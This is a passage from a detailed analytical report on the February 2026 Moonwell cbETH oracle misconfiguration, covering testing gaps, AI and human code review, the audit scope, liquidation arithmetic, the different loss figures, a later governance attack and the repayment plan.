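About three months before MIP-X43 took effect, Moonwell received a public warning about this. After the November failure, Behnke (2025) wrote in *Explained*, published on Halborn's site on 11 November, that the protocol "didn't have guardrails in place to identify unrealistic prices". The article ends by advertising Halborn's advisory services, but its criticism was accurate, and the February loss exposed the same gap.

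### Running the proposal on a copy of the blockchain

A fork test lets developers see what a proposal will do before anyone votes on it. "Fork" here means a private copy of the live blockchain, which the developers can change without affecting the original. For MIP-X43, a fork test with a price comparison would have had four steps:

1. Copy the current state of Base, including Moonwell's contracts, its users' loans and Chainlink's latest prices.
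2. Record the price that Moonwell's oracle gives for each token.
3. Carry out the proposal on the copy, as if token holders had approved it and the timelock had expired.
4. Read all the prices again and compare them with the first list.

In the last step, the price of cbETH would have fallen from about $2,226 to $1.12. The developers could then have corrected the setting and repeated the test without risking users' money.

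This method also solves the problem of choosing a reference price. If a developer writes $2,226 into a test, the number goes out of date as the market moves, and the test may start failing even when the code is correct. A fork test takes both readings from the same moment, so changing the price source should leave them almost identical. The tolerance could then be well below 1 percent, tight enough to catch an error the size of Aave's.

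The same test could count how many loans were open to liquidation before and after the proposal. A routine upgrade should barely change that number, but MIP-X43 affected roughly 181 borrowers.

Fork testing was known at Moonwell, since the instructions for its Solidity assistant list it among the testing strategies, but they do not show whether anyone ran a fork test on this proposal. A fork test that checked only that each price was above zero would also have accepted $1.12.

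As a related safeguard, BlockSec recommends confirming before deployment that each asset uses its intended price source. A test could do this by comparing every entry in the settings with a separate list of approved sources. It would catch a wrong source even if the price looked plausible. But someone has to write the list, and a developer who believed that "cbETHETH_ORACLE" was the right choice might put the same name in both places, a mistake that wouldn't affect a comparison with the old price.

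### Copilot and the human reviewers

Copilot reviewed all four files that the pull request changed and left four comments, according to Rekt. The settings file with the wrong entry was presumably one of those files, so Copilot probably had the faulty line in its input and did not flag it.

To spot the error, a reviewer had to know that ChainlinkOracle expects prices in dollars and that the cbETH feed reports them in ether, and then notice that nothing converted ether to dollars. Those facts are in different parts of the project, and a pull request normally shows only the changed lines and a little of the code around them.

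Rekt does not reproduce Copilot's comments, so it is unclear how close any of them came to the problem. The number of comments is a poor measure of the review's quality. Once a contributor has resolved every comment, the pull request looks finished, even though only the problems the reviewer noticed have been addressed.

The change also passed human review. Rekt does not name the reviewers or describe what they checked, so it is unclear how closely they read the file. The faulty entry was easy to miss in a list of similar names.

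Patrick Collins, of the smart contract security company Cyfrin, gave a different explanation: "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." This may be true in general, but it fits the Moonwell error only loosely, because one wrong name in a list left little room for persuasive code or comments. Claude's careful-looking edits elsewhere in the pull request could still have made the reviewers less suspicious of the list. Only the reviewers could confirm that, and Rekt does not quote them.

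Ohtamaa argued that the person deploying the change should also have checked it manually. One such check would have been to compare the price from the new cbETH wrapper with the price on any exchange, which would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of how the settings file worked. According to Rekt, Ohtamaa concluded that nobody had done this.

### What the Halborn audit covered

In an audit, outside security specialists review code after agreeing with the client on what they will examine. Halborn does not appear to have published a report on MIP-X43 or its OEV wrappers, so it is unclear from the public evidence whether the audit that Moonwell's team described included the cbETH setting.

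Halborn's published reports for Moonwell show how narrow such an audit can be. In February 2025, Halborn assigned one engineer for three days to review contracts that Moonwell had specified in its code repository. On 11 December 2025, Halborn spent one day auditing a contract that divides users' funds between Moonwell and Morpho, and limited the review to the contracts it had received. Neither report covers the wrappers.

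Both reports also identify the exact commit that Halborn examined. If Moonwell's audit took place before someone added the cbETH setting, the auditors could have approved the wrapper without seeing the error. The wrapper worked as intended, passing on the price from whichever source the settings gave it. The faulty setting bypassed the composite oracle, which Halborn had audited in 2023, so the error could have occurred even if that oracle had no flaws.

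Auditors can examine settings and deployment code if the client includes them in the audit. OpenZeppelin's (2025) audit of CapyFi, another lending protocol, covered deployment scripts as well as the contracts. These scripts put contracts on the blockchain and connect them to one another, so reviewing them is a good opportunity to catch a wrong price source.

A much larger loss also shows the limit of auditing only the contracts. Attackers took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues a token for staked ether, through a bridge that moves tokens between blockchains. Runtime Verification, a security company that sells a more mathematical kind of review, reports that the bridge contract worked as designed. The weakness was a setting that let a single outside signer approve transfers, and the attackers compromised that signer. At Moonwell, the setting itself produced the wrong price, so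 nobody had to break into anything.

ForkLog reports that after his first post, Pashov added that a person checks what the AI produces and that a security auditor may check it too. He also advised having experienced security researchers carry out rigorous audits before deployment. An audit would have helped Moonwell only if it included the final settings. If Halborn's audit included them, Halborn missed a serious error. Otherwise, the auditors had no opportunity to find it because Moonwell had not asked them to review those settings.

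Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that Pashov softened his criticism of Claude but still faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough. His criticism of Moonwell is valid regardless of what the audit covered, because a fork test would have caught the error without outside help.

### Why 99.1 percent of the votes did not help

WELL holders approved MIP-X43 with 99.1 percent of the votes cast, weighted by voters' tokens. That figure does not show how many voters examined the code.

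Moonwell's voters sometimes disagree, as they did over Api3's auctions and the security council seat for Anthias Labs. Those proposals involved a choice between suppliers or a change in who held power. MIP-X43 extended a system already running on three feeds and was expected to bring in extra income, so voters had little reason to object.

The mistake would have been hard to see in the proposal. The instruction that changed the price source called setFeed() with the address of a new contract, and a blockchain address is a string of 42 characters with no obvious meaning. To spot the mistake, a voter would have had to look up the contract at that address and check which feed it used.

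The proposal had to include the wrapper's address, so the wrapper was probably already on the blockchain during the vote. If so, a voter with some technical knowledge could have found the error more easily by querying the wrapper's current price, which would have been about 1.12. The vote and the timelock gave people at least five days to do this, but the process evidently did not require anyone to.

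### Ohtamaa's experiment with Claude

After the loss, Ohtamaa gave the pull request to Claude to test the claim that the model was to blame. He asked it to "check what oracle address is incorrect and why". Rekt reports Ohtamaa's conclusions but not Claude's answer, so it is unclear whether the model identified the cbETH feed.

Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence that Claude could have prevented the loss. Claude knew from the prompt that there was an error, that it was in an oracle address and that it made the ETH rate wrong. With these hints, which a reviewer in February didn't have, Claude only had to pick one entry from a list rather than review four files for any kind of mistake.

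The wording also implied that an address was wrong. A model that always named the most suspicious entry would have seemed successful here, but it would also have flagged a correct entry in a pull request with no errors. A fairer experiment would have repeated a neutral request, such as "review these changes", many times on both the faulty version and a corrected one, to measure how often the model found the error and how often it raised a false alarm.

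Ohtamaa mainly argues that an automated integration test catches errors of this kind whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This argument does not depend on the experiment. According to Protos, he also said that Claude can write such tests itself.

The error was so large that almost any comparison with a real price would have revealed it, but somebody has to think of including that comparison in a test. By the team's account, Moonwell had integration tests, and they did not catch the error.

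Claude could presumably have written a price-range check instead of the price test it wrote, but the contributor would first have had to recognise the need and ask for one. A developer or model that writes both the code and its tests may also make the same mistake in both. If it mistakes the exchange rate for a dollar price, it may write a test that expects 1.12, which will then pass despite the error. The expected price should come from a separate source, such as the old oracle or an exchange.

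### How well AI finds flaws without a hint

On 18 February 2026, three days after the loss, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark that comes closer to the task of an unprompted reviewer. It measures how well AI agents find, fix and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports 120, from 40 real audits.

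In the detection test, an AI agent examines a project's code without being told where the flaws are. Its score is the share of flaws documented by professional auditors that it finds, according to Beam AI's *OpenAI and Paradigm's EVMBench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 45.6 percent, which means it missed more than half of the known flaws.

Agents did better when they had a definite goal. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 72.2 percent of attempts to exploit a flaw. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 24 flaws for that test and 120 for detection, so the exploit and detection scores are not directly comparable. The difference is still plausible, because an agent trying to steal test money can see whether an attack worked, while an agent looking for flaws cannot easily tell when it has found them all. Ohtamaa's prompt gave Claude some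 of the advantage of a definite goal by telling it what to look for.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench study of December 2025 also focused on attacks. Anthropic reported that AI agents in the study exploited smart contracts for $4.6 million in simulation. Turning flaws in contracts into profit is a different skill from noticing a wrong setting during a routine review.

The detection score has weaknesses too. OpenZeppelin (2026) examined EVMbench and found at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. The benchmark contains 120 flaws, so an agent that correctly dismissed all four would lose about 3 percentage points. OpenZeppelin sells audits and has an interest in how people judge its AI competitors, but the correction is too small to change the overall result. The score also does not count false alarms, which is a bigger limitation for a team like Moonwell's because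 a reviewer that raises hundreds of them can hide the warning that matters.

EVMbench also probably contains few errors in settings like Moonwell's. The flaws it tests for come from audited code and the reports of auditing contests, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. Audits often leave out the settings of a particular deployment. The figure of 45.6 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that Claude would have found the cbETH error. The real chance could have been higher, since pull request 578 changed only four files, or lower, since recognising the error required knowledge from elsewhere in the project.

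AI review has developed since then. According to *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026), many security firms had reported by September 2026 finding dozens of flaws by directing AI agents at code. Dahlgren's firm, Trail of Bits, also used agents to build checking tools before its auditors began reading. Over six months, the agents built several tools for the Miden VM, a system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds.

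Moonwell needed only a simple script that printed every token's price before and after a proposal. An agent could have written it, and from then on it would have caught this kind of error without relying on the agent's attention.

The cbETH mistake was a logic bug, meaning that the software ran normally but broke an unwritten rule, in this case that every price source must report dollars. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause crashes or other failures that automated tools detect. (A "bug oracle" is a way of recognising a failure and is unrelated to price oracles.) Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and got the best results from the simplest methods. This suggests that simply asking a model to review code is worthwhile, even for a small team, although it does not establish how reliably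 a model would notice one wrong price feed.

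## How the wrong price turned into losses

The false price of $1.12 let two groups take cbETH for a tiny fraction of its value. Liquidators repaid about a dollar of other people's debt for each token they took. A smaller group deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH that they had no financial reason to return. The borrowing probably produced more than half of the $1.78 million of bad debt, although press accounts focus on the liquidators.

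### What liquidators paid

Moonwell is a "Compound v2 lending protocol", according to Base's *Moonwell Plugin*, which means that it follows the design of an older platform called Compound. In that design, a formula determines how much collateral a liquidator receives:

collateral seized = debt repaid × liquidation bonus ÷ collateral price

The bonus is a multiplier slightly above 1, such as the 1.1 in the earlier example, where repaying $500 brought in $550 of cbETH. The blogger cursedid0l sets out the full formula, which also converts the result into the receipts that depositors hold for their tokens. The liquidator collects these receipts and can exchange them for the tokens.

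Because the formula divides by the collateral price, a price that is too low gives the liquidator too much collateral. Suppose the bonus is 1.1 and cbETH is really worth $2,200. A liquidator who repays $1,000 should receive half a token:

$1,000 × 1.1 ÷ $2,200 = 0.5 cbETH

At the false price, the same payment buys almost two thousand times as much:

$1,000 × 1.1 ÷ $1.12 ≈ 982 cbETH

Those tokens would be worth about $2.16 million.

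The bonus multiplier of 1.1 comes from test code, reproduced in the security database Vulners, that was written for a 2023 audit contest on Moonwell. The live setting in February 2026 may have been different, but that would hardly affect the result. Liquidators took 1,096.317 cbETH, worth about $2.44 million, which Moonwell valued at about $1,228. They would have repaid that amount with no bonus, or about $1,116 with a 10 percent bonus.

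The liquidators may not have kept quite all of the cbETH they seized. Compound's design allows the protocol to take part of the liquidation bonus. In an example from Compound's documentation, the bonus is 8 percent, with 5.2 percentage points going to the liquidator and 2.8 to the protocol's reserves. A similar split at Moonwell would have returned roughly 30 of the seized cbETH, worth less than $70,000, to its reserves.

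### What happened to one borrower

Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and owed $10,000 in USDC. For Moonwell's launch on Base, the risk adviser Gauntlet had proposed letting users borrow up to 73 percent of the value of their cbETH. At that limit, this borrower could have owed up to $16,060, so the loan was safe.

When MIP-X43 took effect, Moonwell valued the 10 cbETH at $11.20, and the limit fell to about $8.18. With a 10 percent bonus, a liquidator could take all 10 tokens by repaying very little:

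$11.20 ÷ 1.1 ≈ $10.18

The borrower then had no collateral and still owed $9,989.82.

Moonwell uses a percentage called the close factor to limit how much of a loan a liquidator can repay at once. CodeHawks' *`fixUser()` only fully liquidates and ignores Close Factor* (2024) quotes the Moonwell code that enforces this limit. Zealynx Academy, a site that teaches smart contract security, explains that a close factor of 50 percent lets a borrower keep some collateral and limits the damage if someone manipulates the oracle.

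The close factor gave no protection here, because it caps the debt a liquidator repays, not the collateral the liquidator takes. A 50 percent close factor would allow a liquidator to repay $5,000 of this borrower's debt, about 490 times the payment needed to take all the collateral. Even a 5 percent close factor would have allowed $500. With a 50 percent close factor, the borrower would have kept some cbETH after one liquidation only if the false price had been above $550, a quarter of the real price.

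The liquidator gained $21,989.82, the real value of the collateral minus the $10.18 payment. Of this, $12,000 was the borrower's equity, meaning the amount by which the collateral had exceeded the debt. The rest was the unpaid debt:

$21,989.82 gained = $12,000 of lost equity + $9,989.82 of bad debt

The liquidator's gain equals the borrower's lost equity plus the bad debt, whatever the size of the loan. If C is the real value of the collateral, D the original debt and R the amount repaid, the lost equity is C − D and the bad debt is D − R. These add up to C − R, which is the liquidator's gain.

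This calculation assumes that the borrower keeps the $10,000 of borrowed USDC and never repays the remaining debt, which limits the borrower's loss to $12,000. A borrower who did repay it would lose nearly $22,000 and leave no bad debt.

### Borrowing cbETH at the false price

Liquidators took cbETH that borrowers had pledged as collateral. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) and Rekt both report that other users borrowed cbETH. These users deposited a different token as collateral, received cbETH valued at $1.12 each, and kept it.

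Gauntlet's launch proposal set the borrowing limit for USDC at 80 percent, so a deposit of $14 would support a loan of $11.20. At the false price, that was enough to borrow 10 cbETH, which had a real value of $22,000. At the real price, the same deposit would have supported a loan of about 0.005 cbETH. Gauntlet later proposed raising the limit to 82 percent, but this would have reduced the necessary deposit only to $13.66, so the exact limit in February made little difference.

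A user who took such a loan had no financial reason to repay it, because repaying meant giving up $22,000 of cbETH to recover $14 of USDC.

While the oracle was wrong, Moonwell's contracts treated these loans as sound. A debt valued at $11.20 against a $14 deposit was within the borrowing limit, so no liquidator could intervene. Once the oracle reported the real price again, the debt would be valued at $22,000, with the same $14 behind it.

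Collateral barely limited how much users could borrow this way. The main limits were the amount of cbETH left in the pool and the borrow cap, which Anthias Labs cut to almost nothing about four minutes after the price changed. Anyone who took out a new loan of this kind had to notice the error, deposit collateral and borrow in that time. This would have favoured people who had automated tools or had found the mistake while the proposal was still waiting to take effect.

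The false price also gave people who had borrowed cbETH before 15 February a chance to withdraw their collateral and abandon their debt. Suppose someone had deposited $10,000 of USDC and owed 3 cbETH, really worth $6,600. Moonwell would have valued that debt at $3.36, which needs only $4.20 of collateral at an 80 percent limit, so the borrower could have withdrawn nearly all of the USDC. This would have left the same kind of bad debt as new borrowing, and a lower borrow cap would not have prevented it. Rekt and CoinDesk mention only new borrowing, so it may not have happened.

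### Bad debt in eleven tokens

The $1.78 million consists of debts in eleven tokens, which Rekt lists in dollars.

| Token owed | What it is | Bad debt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cbETH | Coinbase's staked ether | $1,033,393 | 58.1% |
| WETH | Ether in a form that smart contracts can handle like other tokens | $478,998 | 26.9% |
| USDC | Dollar token | $232,584 | 13.1% |
| EURC | Euro token | $11,566 | 0.7% |
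| cbBTC | Coinbase's bitcoin token | $11,442 | 0.6% |
| cbXRP | Coinbase's token for the cryptocurrency XRP | $7,947 | 0.4% |
| DAI | Dollar token | $1,520 | 0.1% |
| USDS | Dollar token | $1,052 | 0.1% |
| AERO | Token of the Aerodrome exchange | $204 | Under 0.1% |
| MORPHO | Token of the lending protocol Morpho | $171 | Under 0.1% |
| wstETH | Another staked-ether token | $164 | Under 0.1% |

These rounded amounts add up to $1,779,041; the exact total is $1,779,044.83. The eight smallest amounts come to only $34,066. About 85 percent of the bad debt is in cbETH and WETH, so its dollar value changes with the price of ether, and the total is accurate only for the time of the count.

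The large WETH line shows that even cautious borrowers were exposed. The prices of cbETH and WETH normally move together, so someone who deposits one and borrows the other faces little risk from a fall in the price of ether. That protection failed when the oracle cut only the price of cbETH.

Rekt attributes the bad debt to both liquidations and over-borrowing but doesn't divide it between them. The tokens owed are a good indication of the split. A liquidated borrower still owes whatever they had borrowed, and people who deposit cbETH usually want to borrow something else, such as dollars or WETH. The error would not have exposed someone who borrowed only cbETH against cbETH to liquidation, because the false price reduced the value of the collateral and the debt in the same proportion.

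Some of the cbETH debt could still have come from liquidations, for instance if a borrower with cbETH as collateral owed both cbETH and USDC. The USDC debt would have made the loan eligible for liquidation, and the cbETH debt would have remained after the collateral was gone. This arrangement is less common and is unlikely to account for much of the $1,033,393.

The size of the loans also suggests that liquidations did not cause all $1.78 million of the bad debt. If they had, the affected borrowers would have owed about 73 percent of the $2.44 million of cbETH they lost. That equals the limit Gauntlet proposed at launch, and borrowers rarely borrow that close to it because a small fall in price would expose them to liquidation. Without the cbETH line of the bad debt, the figure is about 31 percent, which is much more plausible. The comparison is rough because some borrowers also had other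 collateral.

Over-borrowing therefore probably caused most, and perhaps all, of the $1,033,393. At $2,200 per token, that amount is about 470 cbETH, which users could have borrowed with only about $660 of USDC as collateral. CoinDesk describes the over-borrowers as a smaller group who increased the losses further. This is accurate about their number but understates their share of the bad debt.

### Why there are three loss figures

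Reports of the incident put the loss at $1.78 million, $2.44 million or $2.68 million. The table shows what each figure measures and how much the example borrower, who owed $10,000 and lost 10 cbETH, would add to it.

| Figure | What it measures | Example borrower |
|---|---|---|
| $1.78 million | Debts with no collateral left to cover them, including over-borrowed cbETH | $9,989.82 |
| $2.44 million | Market value of the cbETH that liquidators seized | $22,000 |
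| $2.68 million | Moonwell's estimate of the net losses of about 181 liquidated borrowers | $21,989.82 |

The OECD's incident monitor and Web3 Is Going Just Great put the loss at $1.78 million. This is the best figure for the damage to the protocol and its lenders, but it leaves out the equity that liquidated borrowers lost.

Moonwell calculated the $2.68 million for its repayment plan by valuing each borrower's seized cbETH at $2,200 per token and subtracting the debt that liquidators had repaid, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) and The Cryptonomist. It did not subtract the remaining debt, so the result is a borrower's full loss only if the borrower still pays that debt, whereas the bad debt figure is based on the assumption that nobody will.

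Adding $1.78 million to $2.68 million would count the unpaid debts of liquidated borrowers twice. Adding the $2.44 million as well would count most of the seized collateral again. A better estimate of the total amount taken combines the seized collateral with the cbETH that users over-borrowed:

$2.44 million + $1.03 million ≈ $3.47 million

If over-borrowing caused all of the cbETH bad debt, lenders or Moonwell's reserves had to bear $1.78 million of the total, and liquidated borrowers lost the other $1.69 million or so in equity.

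Moonwell's figure of $2.68 million is inconsistent with Anthias Labs' figure of $2.44 million. Moonwell subtracted the debt repaid and used a slightly lower price, so its figure should be slightly lower for the same collateral. At $2,200 each, the 1,096.317 cbETH are worth about $2.41 million, which is about $270,000 less than Moonwell's figure. Liquidators would have had to seize roughly 122 more cbETH to reach $2.68 million.

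Later liquidations are one possible explanation. BlockSec reports that liquidators took the 1,096 cbETH within minutes, while Moonwell's calculation covers liquidations up to 18 February. Rekt reports that liquidations continued after Moonwell cut the caps. But the news site Catenaa (2026) still gave the total as 1,096.317 cbETH on 26 February. Bots also had a strong incentive to take all the available collateral at once, so they probably would not have left a tenth of it for later. None of these accounts explains why the two figures differ.

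### Whether it was a hack

People disagree about whether to call the incident a hack or an exploit. Rekt wrote, "No hack. No hacker." Token holders had approved the faulty setting, and Moonwell's contracts then carried out liquidations and loans according to their rules. Nobody broke into the contracts, stole a password or changed the price.

Security companies often use the words more broadly. BlockSec classifies the cause as a misconfiguration, but it also lists the case among the week's "attack incidents" and says Moonwell was "exploited". Rekt is also inconsistent, referring to "two attack vectors" in the same article that denies there was a hack.

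The word "exploit" fits the over-borrowers better than the liquidators. Liquidation bots repay any loan that the protocol marks as unsafe, and Moonwell depends on them to do so. Their owners may not have known about the error until they received the cbETH. Over-borrowing has no routine purpose, so a user who put up $14 to borrow $22,000 of cbETH was almost certainly relying on the price being wrong, whether they acted by hand or had written a bot to look for such mistakes.

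The people who profited in February found a false price that Moonwell had created. Moonwell's loss in August 2026 was closer to an ordinary attack because the attacker, according to COIN360, moved the price on purpose.

Rekt says the bots "did nothing illegal", but it cites no court ruling or legal opinion. The contracts allowed the transactions, but that doesn't settle whether someone may legally keep property obtained through another party's obvious mistake. The answer could differ between a liquidator and an over-borrower.

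## How Moonwell responded and planned to repay users

Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, stopped new cbETH loans about four minutes after the price changed. The false price lasted for days because correcting it required a governance vote. Moonwell then proposed to repay the liquidated borrowers over a year, mostly from future income. Six months later, people on its governance forum were still arguing about who should pay.

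### The first four minutes

MIP-X43 took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. According to Rekt, Anthias noticed the wrong price four minutes later and cut the borrow cap for cbETH to 0.01. The Defiant also gives four minutes but credits Moonwell's "contributors", while Catenaa says only that the error was detected "within minutes" and adds that the supply cap was cut too. These accounts are compatible, but the four minutes are the time it took to change the caps, not how long the error lasted.

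The new cap of 0.01 cbETH, worth about $22 at the real price, blocked all further borrowing of cbETH because users already owed far more than that. It had no effect on liquidations, and even a cap of zero would not have stopped them, because the contracts check the caps only when someone deposits or borrows. A liquidator repays part of an existing debt, which reduces the total borrowed, and receives collateral that is already in the pool.

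Borrowers could still protect themselves by repaying their loans or depositing other collateral, but few had time because the first liquidations came in the same block as the faulty price.

Borrowers with several kinds of collateral could have lost their cbETH later. Suppose someone had deposited cbETH and $5,000 of USDC, and owed $3,900 of WETH. With a borrowing limit of 80 percent, the USDC alone supported $4,000 of debt, so the loan was safe even with cbETH priced at $1.12. But if ether's price had risen 3 percent, the debt would have grown to $4,017, and a liquidator could then have taken the cbETH at the false price.

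### Why the price stayed wrong for days

Only token holders could replace the price source for cbETH. According to Moonwell, voting on a proposal lasts three days. The contract that carries out decisions sent from another network adds a 24-hour timelock, according to a governance text on Goverland, for a total of four days. Rekt and The Defiant put the whole process at five days, perhaps because they include a waiting period before voting opens. Rekt also refers to a "five-day timelock", but most of the delay came from the vote.

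If a developer had proposed a correction as soon as Anthias noticed the error, the five days would have ended at about 18:05 on 20 February. Catenaa described the issue as corrected on 26 February. The correct price therefore probably returned between those dates, but neither Rekt nor The Defiant gives a time.

The period for which Moonwell offered compensation ended earlier, on 18 February. A three-day vote that began on the evening of the loss would have finished that day, and Goverland describes a group of guardians who can skip the 24-hour timelock after pausing the contract. However, that power is mainly meant for when the bridge that carries decisions between networks fails, and Rekt reports that nobody could bypass the delay. News outlets reported the plan on 19 February, so Moonwell may have chosen 18 February because it was finishing its calculations then.

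Whichever of these dates is correct, the false price lasted about three days or more. Rekt's article reports that liquidations continued after Anthias changed the caps, although its opening phrase, "Four minutes of chaos", could suggest a much shorter period.

### Whether anyone could have paused liquidations

Lending protocols based on Compound often let a small group stop some operations without a vote. Gauntlet's *guide to protocol risk controls* calls this role the pause guardian and explains that several people usually share control of it. According to Goverland, the pause guardian on Moonwell's Moonriver deployment could stop deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations at any time.

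The February loss happened on Base, where Moonwell also follows Compound's design. That design includes a switch that stops liquidators from seizing collateral, as cursedid0l shows in the code. So Moonwell probably had the technical means to pause liquidations on Base, but it is unclear who controlled the switch in February or whether they considered using it.

Pausing liquidations would also have been risky. The switch cursedid0l describes applies to every token, so Moonwell would have had to suspend all liquidations on Base, perhaps until the vote on the new price source ended. If ether had fallen sharply during the pause, other loans could have turned into bad debt.

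A pause at 18:05 would also have come too late for most borrowers, because bots took nearly all the cbETH in the first minutes. Moonwell's estimate of borrowers' losses is about $270,000 higher than the early seizures can explain. If later liquidations account for that difference, the pause could have saved borrowers roughly that amount.

### The governance attack of March 2026

An attack five weeks later showed why Moonwell delays its decisions. On 24 March, someone bought 40.17 million MFAM, the voting token for the Moonriver deployment, for $1,808. The buyer then submitted a proposal called "Protocol Recovery – Admin Migration", which would have handed control of seven lending markets and their oracle to the buyer's contract. MEXC's *Moonwell is battling a governance attack* (2026) reports that the contract already contained instructions for draining the markets.

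The attacker alone could supply the 40 million tokens required for a valid vote. Buying the tokens, submitting the proposal and voting for it took 11 minutes, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026). About $1.08 million was at risk, nearly 600 times what the attacker had spent.

The proposal covered only Moonriver, which Moonwell had closed to borrowing in January and where some users still had deposits. DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808* describes the target as the entire protocol, but the sum at risk was a little over 1 percent of the roughly $85 million Moonwell held across all its networks.

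Opponents had until 27 March to vote. They could not buy more MFAM to outvote the attacker, because the vote counted only tokens held when it began. But existing holders had enough tokens to defeat the proposal, and by 26 March about two-thirds of the votes were against it. If the attacker cast all the votes in favour, opponents had cast roughly 80 million.

Blockful, a company that monitors governance votes, warned that the attacker might have more tokens in other wallets and use them at the last moment. Even then, the timelock would have left 24 hours before the attacker could take control. Moonwell had an emergency group for this situation, the Break Glass Guardian. Any two of its three signers could move control of the contracts back to a safe address without waiting for the timelock.

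The proposal probably failed, since most votes were against it the day before voting closed, but The Block, DL News and MEXC published their accounts before the result. In August, Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* listed "a $1 million governance attack in March" among the exploits. This may not mean that the attacker got the money, because the site's original report, *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*, gave the same figure before voting closed as the amount the attacker could take.

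Without a delay, the attacker could have taken control before most token holders knew about the vote. MEXC gives the example of Beanstalk, a crypto protocol that lost $181 million in April 2022 when an attacker borrowed voting power and used it to pass a proposal that took effect immediately.

WELL, which controls the much larger deployment on Base, costs more to acquire than MFAM, but not prohibitively so. Voters cast 60.5 million WELL in the November 2025 vote on bad debt. At the $0.0035 price The Defiant reported in August 2026, that many tokens would cost about $212,000, although buying them would push up the price.

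Moonwell could keep the delay for new decisions but allow some quick corrections, such as letting a guardian return a token to its previous price source but not choose a new one. That would have restored the price of cbETH within minutes and given a thief little to exploit. It would not help if the old source had also failed, as Chainlink's wrsETH feed did in November 2025.

### The repayment plan

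The plan that news outlets reported on 19 February covered roughly 181 borrowers with combined losses of about $2.68 million. Moonwell's team said these users "were harmed through no fault of their own", according to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident* (2026). For every liquidation in the period, the team calculated the loss by valuing the seized cbETH at $2,200 per token and subtracting the debt that liquidators had repaid. For the borrower in the earlier example, who lost 10 cbETH, this gives a loss of $21,989.82.

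Moonwell proposed to divide about $310,000 among the borrowers immediately, in proportion to their losses. This would cover 11.6 percent of total losses, or about $2,544 for the example borrower. The remaining $2.37 million would come from Moonwell's share of interest and from OEV income over a period of up to 12 months. The Cryptonomist reports that borrowers would collect the money through Sablier, a service that releases tokens gradually, and lose anything unclaimed after 12 months.

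This calculation does not specify what happens to the borrower's remaining debt, and MEXC and The Cryptonomist mention no requirement to repay it. The borrower in the example still owes $9,989.82 but also has the $10,000 of USDC from the original loan. A borrower who receives full compensation and repays the debt ends up where they started, while one who takes the compensation and never repays gains almost $10,000 at the lenders' expense.

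Because the price is fixed, borrowers also miss any later rise in cbETH's price. Ether was trading at $2,280 in early November, according to Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026). At 1.12 ether per cbETH, the example borrower's $21,989.82 would then have bought about 8.6 of the 10 tokens lost.

### Where the money would come from

The first $310,000 was to come from the Apollo treasury, which belonged to holders of MFAM on Moonriver, a different network from the one where users had lost money. According to another article reposted by MEXC, this treasury was separate from that of the Moonwell organisation on Base. Moonwell wanted to merge the two organisations now that Moonriver had closed. MFAM holders would be able to exchange their tokens for stkWELL, a staked form of WELL, at a ratio of 1 to 1.5.

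Only MFAM held when Moonwell submitted the proposal would qualify for the exchange. Holders could therefore sell their tokens afterwards and keep their claim to stkWELL, while buyers got only the votes. This may have helped make MFAM so cheap in March, although the closure of Moonriver had already left the token with little use.

The larger part of the plan, the remaining $2.37 million, depended on Moonwell earning about $197,500 a month for borrowers. In August, The Defiant said the $8.7 million loss from that month's attack was more than four times Moonwell's annualised revenue. That implies revenue of less than $2.2 million a year, or about $181,000 a month. At that rate, a full year's revenue would not have covered the $2.37 million.

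Income from OEV was unlikely to make up the difference. The first version of the wrapper had earned $7.00 on Base in more than four months, and later versions would have had to earn far more to make a meaningful contribution.

### The November 2025 vote on bad debt

Moonwell had also told lenders that future revenue would help pay for its earlier failures. In *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, from November 2025, Fechuky proposed using the roughly $1.7 million in reserves on Base to cover about the same amount of bad debt from the October crash. The reserves could not also cover the roughly $3.7 million from the wrsETH failure. Fechuky proposed starting with the markets users cared about most and repaying the rest from revenue "over time".

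Token holders approved the proposal with 91.59 percent of the votes, according to DefiLlama. Only 2.7 percent opposed it, and the rest abstained. Rekt reports that after the February loss, users on Moonwell's forum cited this decision as a precedent. They had a reasonable argument that Moonwell should treat its own mistake at least as generously as a market crash, but the two cases differ in who would receive the money and where it would come from.

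| | November 2025 proposal | February 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Lenders in pools with bad debt | Borrowers who lost cbETH |
| Amount | About $1.7 million | About $2.68 million |
| Source | Existing reserves on Base | $310,000 from the Apollo treasury, the rest from future income |
| Outcome | Approved with 91.59 percent | Repayments still in dispute in August 2026 |

If Moonwell carried out the November decision in full, it had spent most of those reserves by February and could not simply do the same again. Any revenue it gave to the cbETH borrowers would also delay repayment of the November debt.

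The February plan did not directly repay the $1.78 million in new bad debt either. Liquidated borrowers could clear up to about $746,000 of it if they used their compensation to pay off their loans. Over-borrowers, who had no reason to repay, owed most of the remaining $1.03 million.

### What users had received by November 2026

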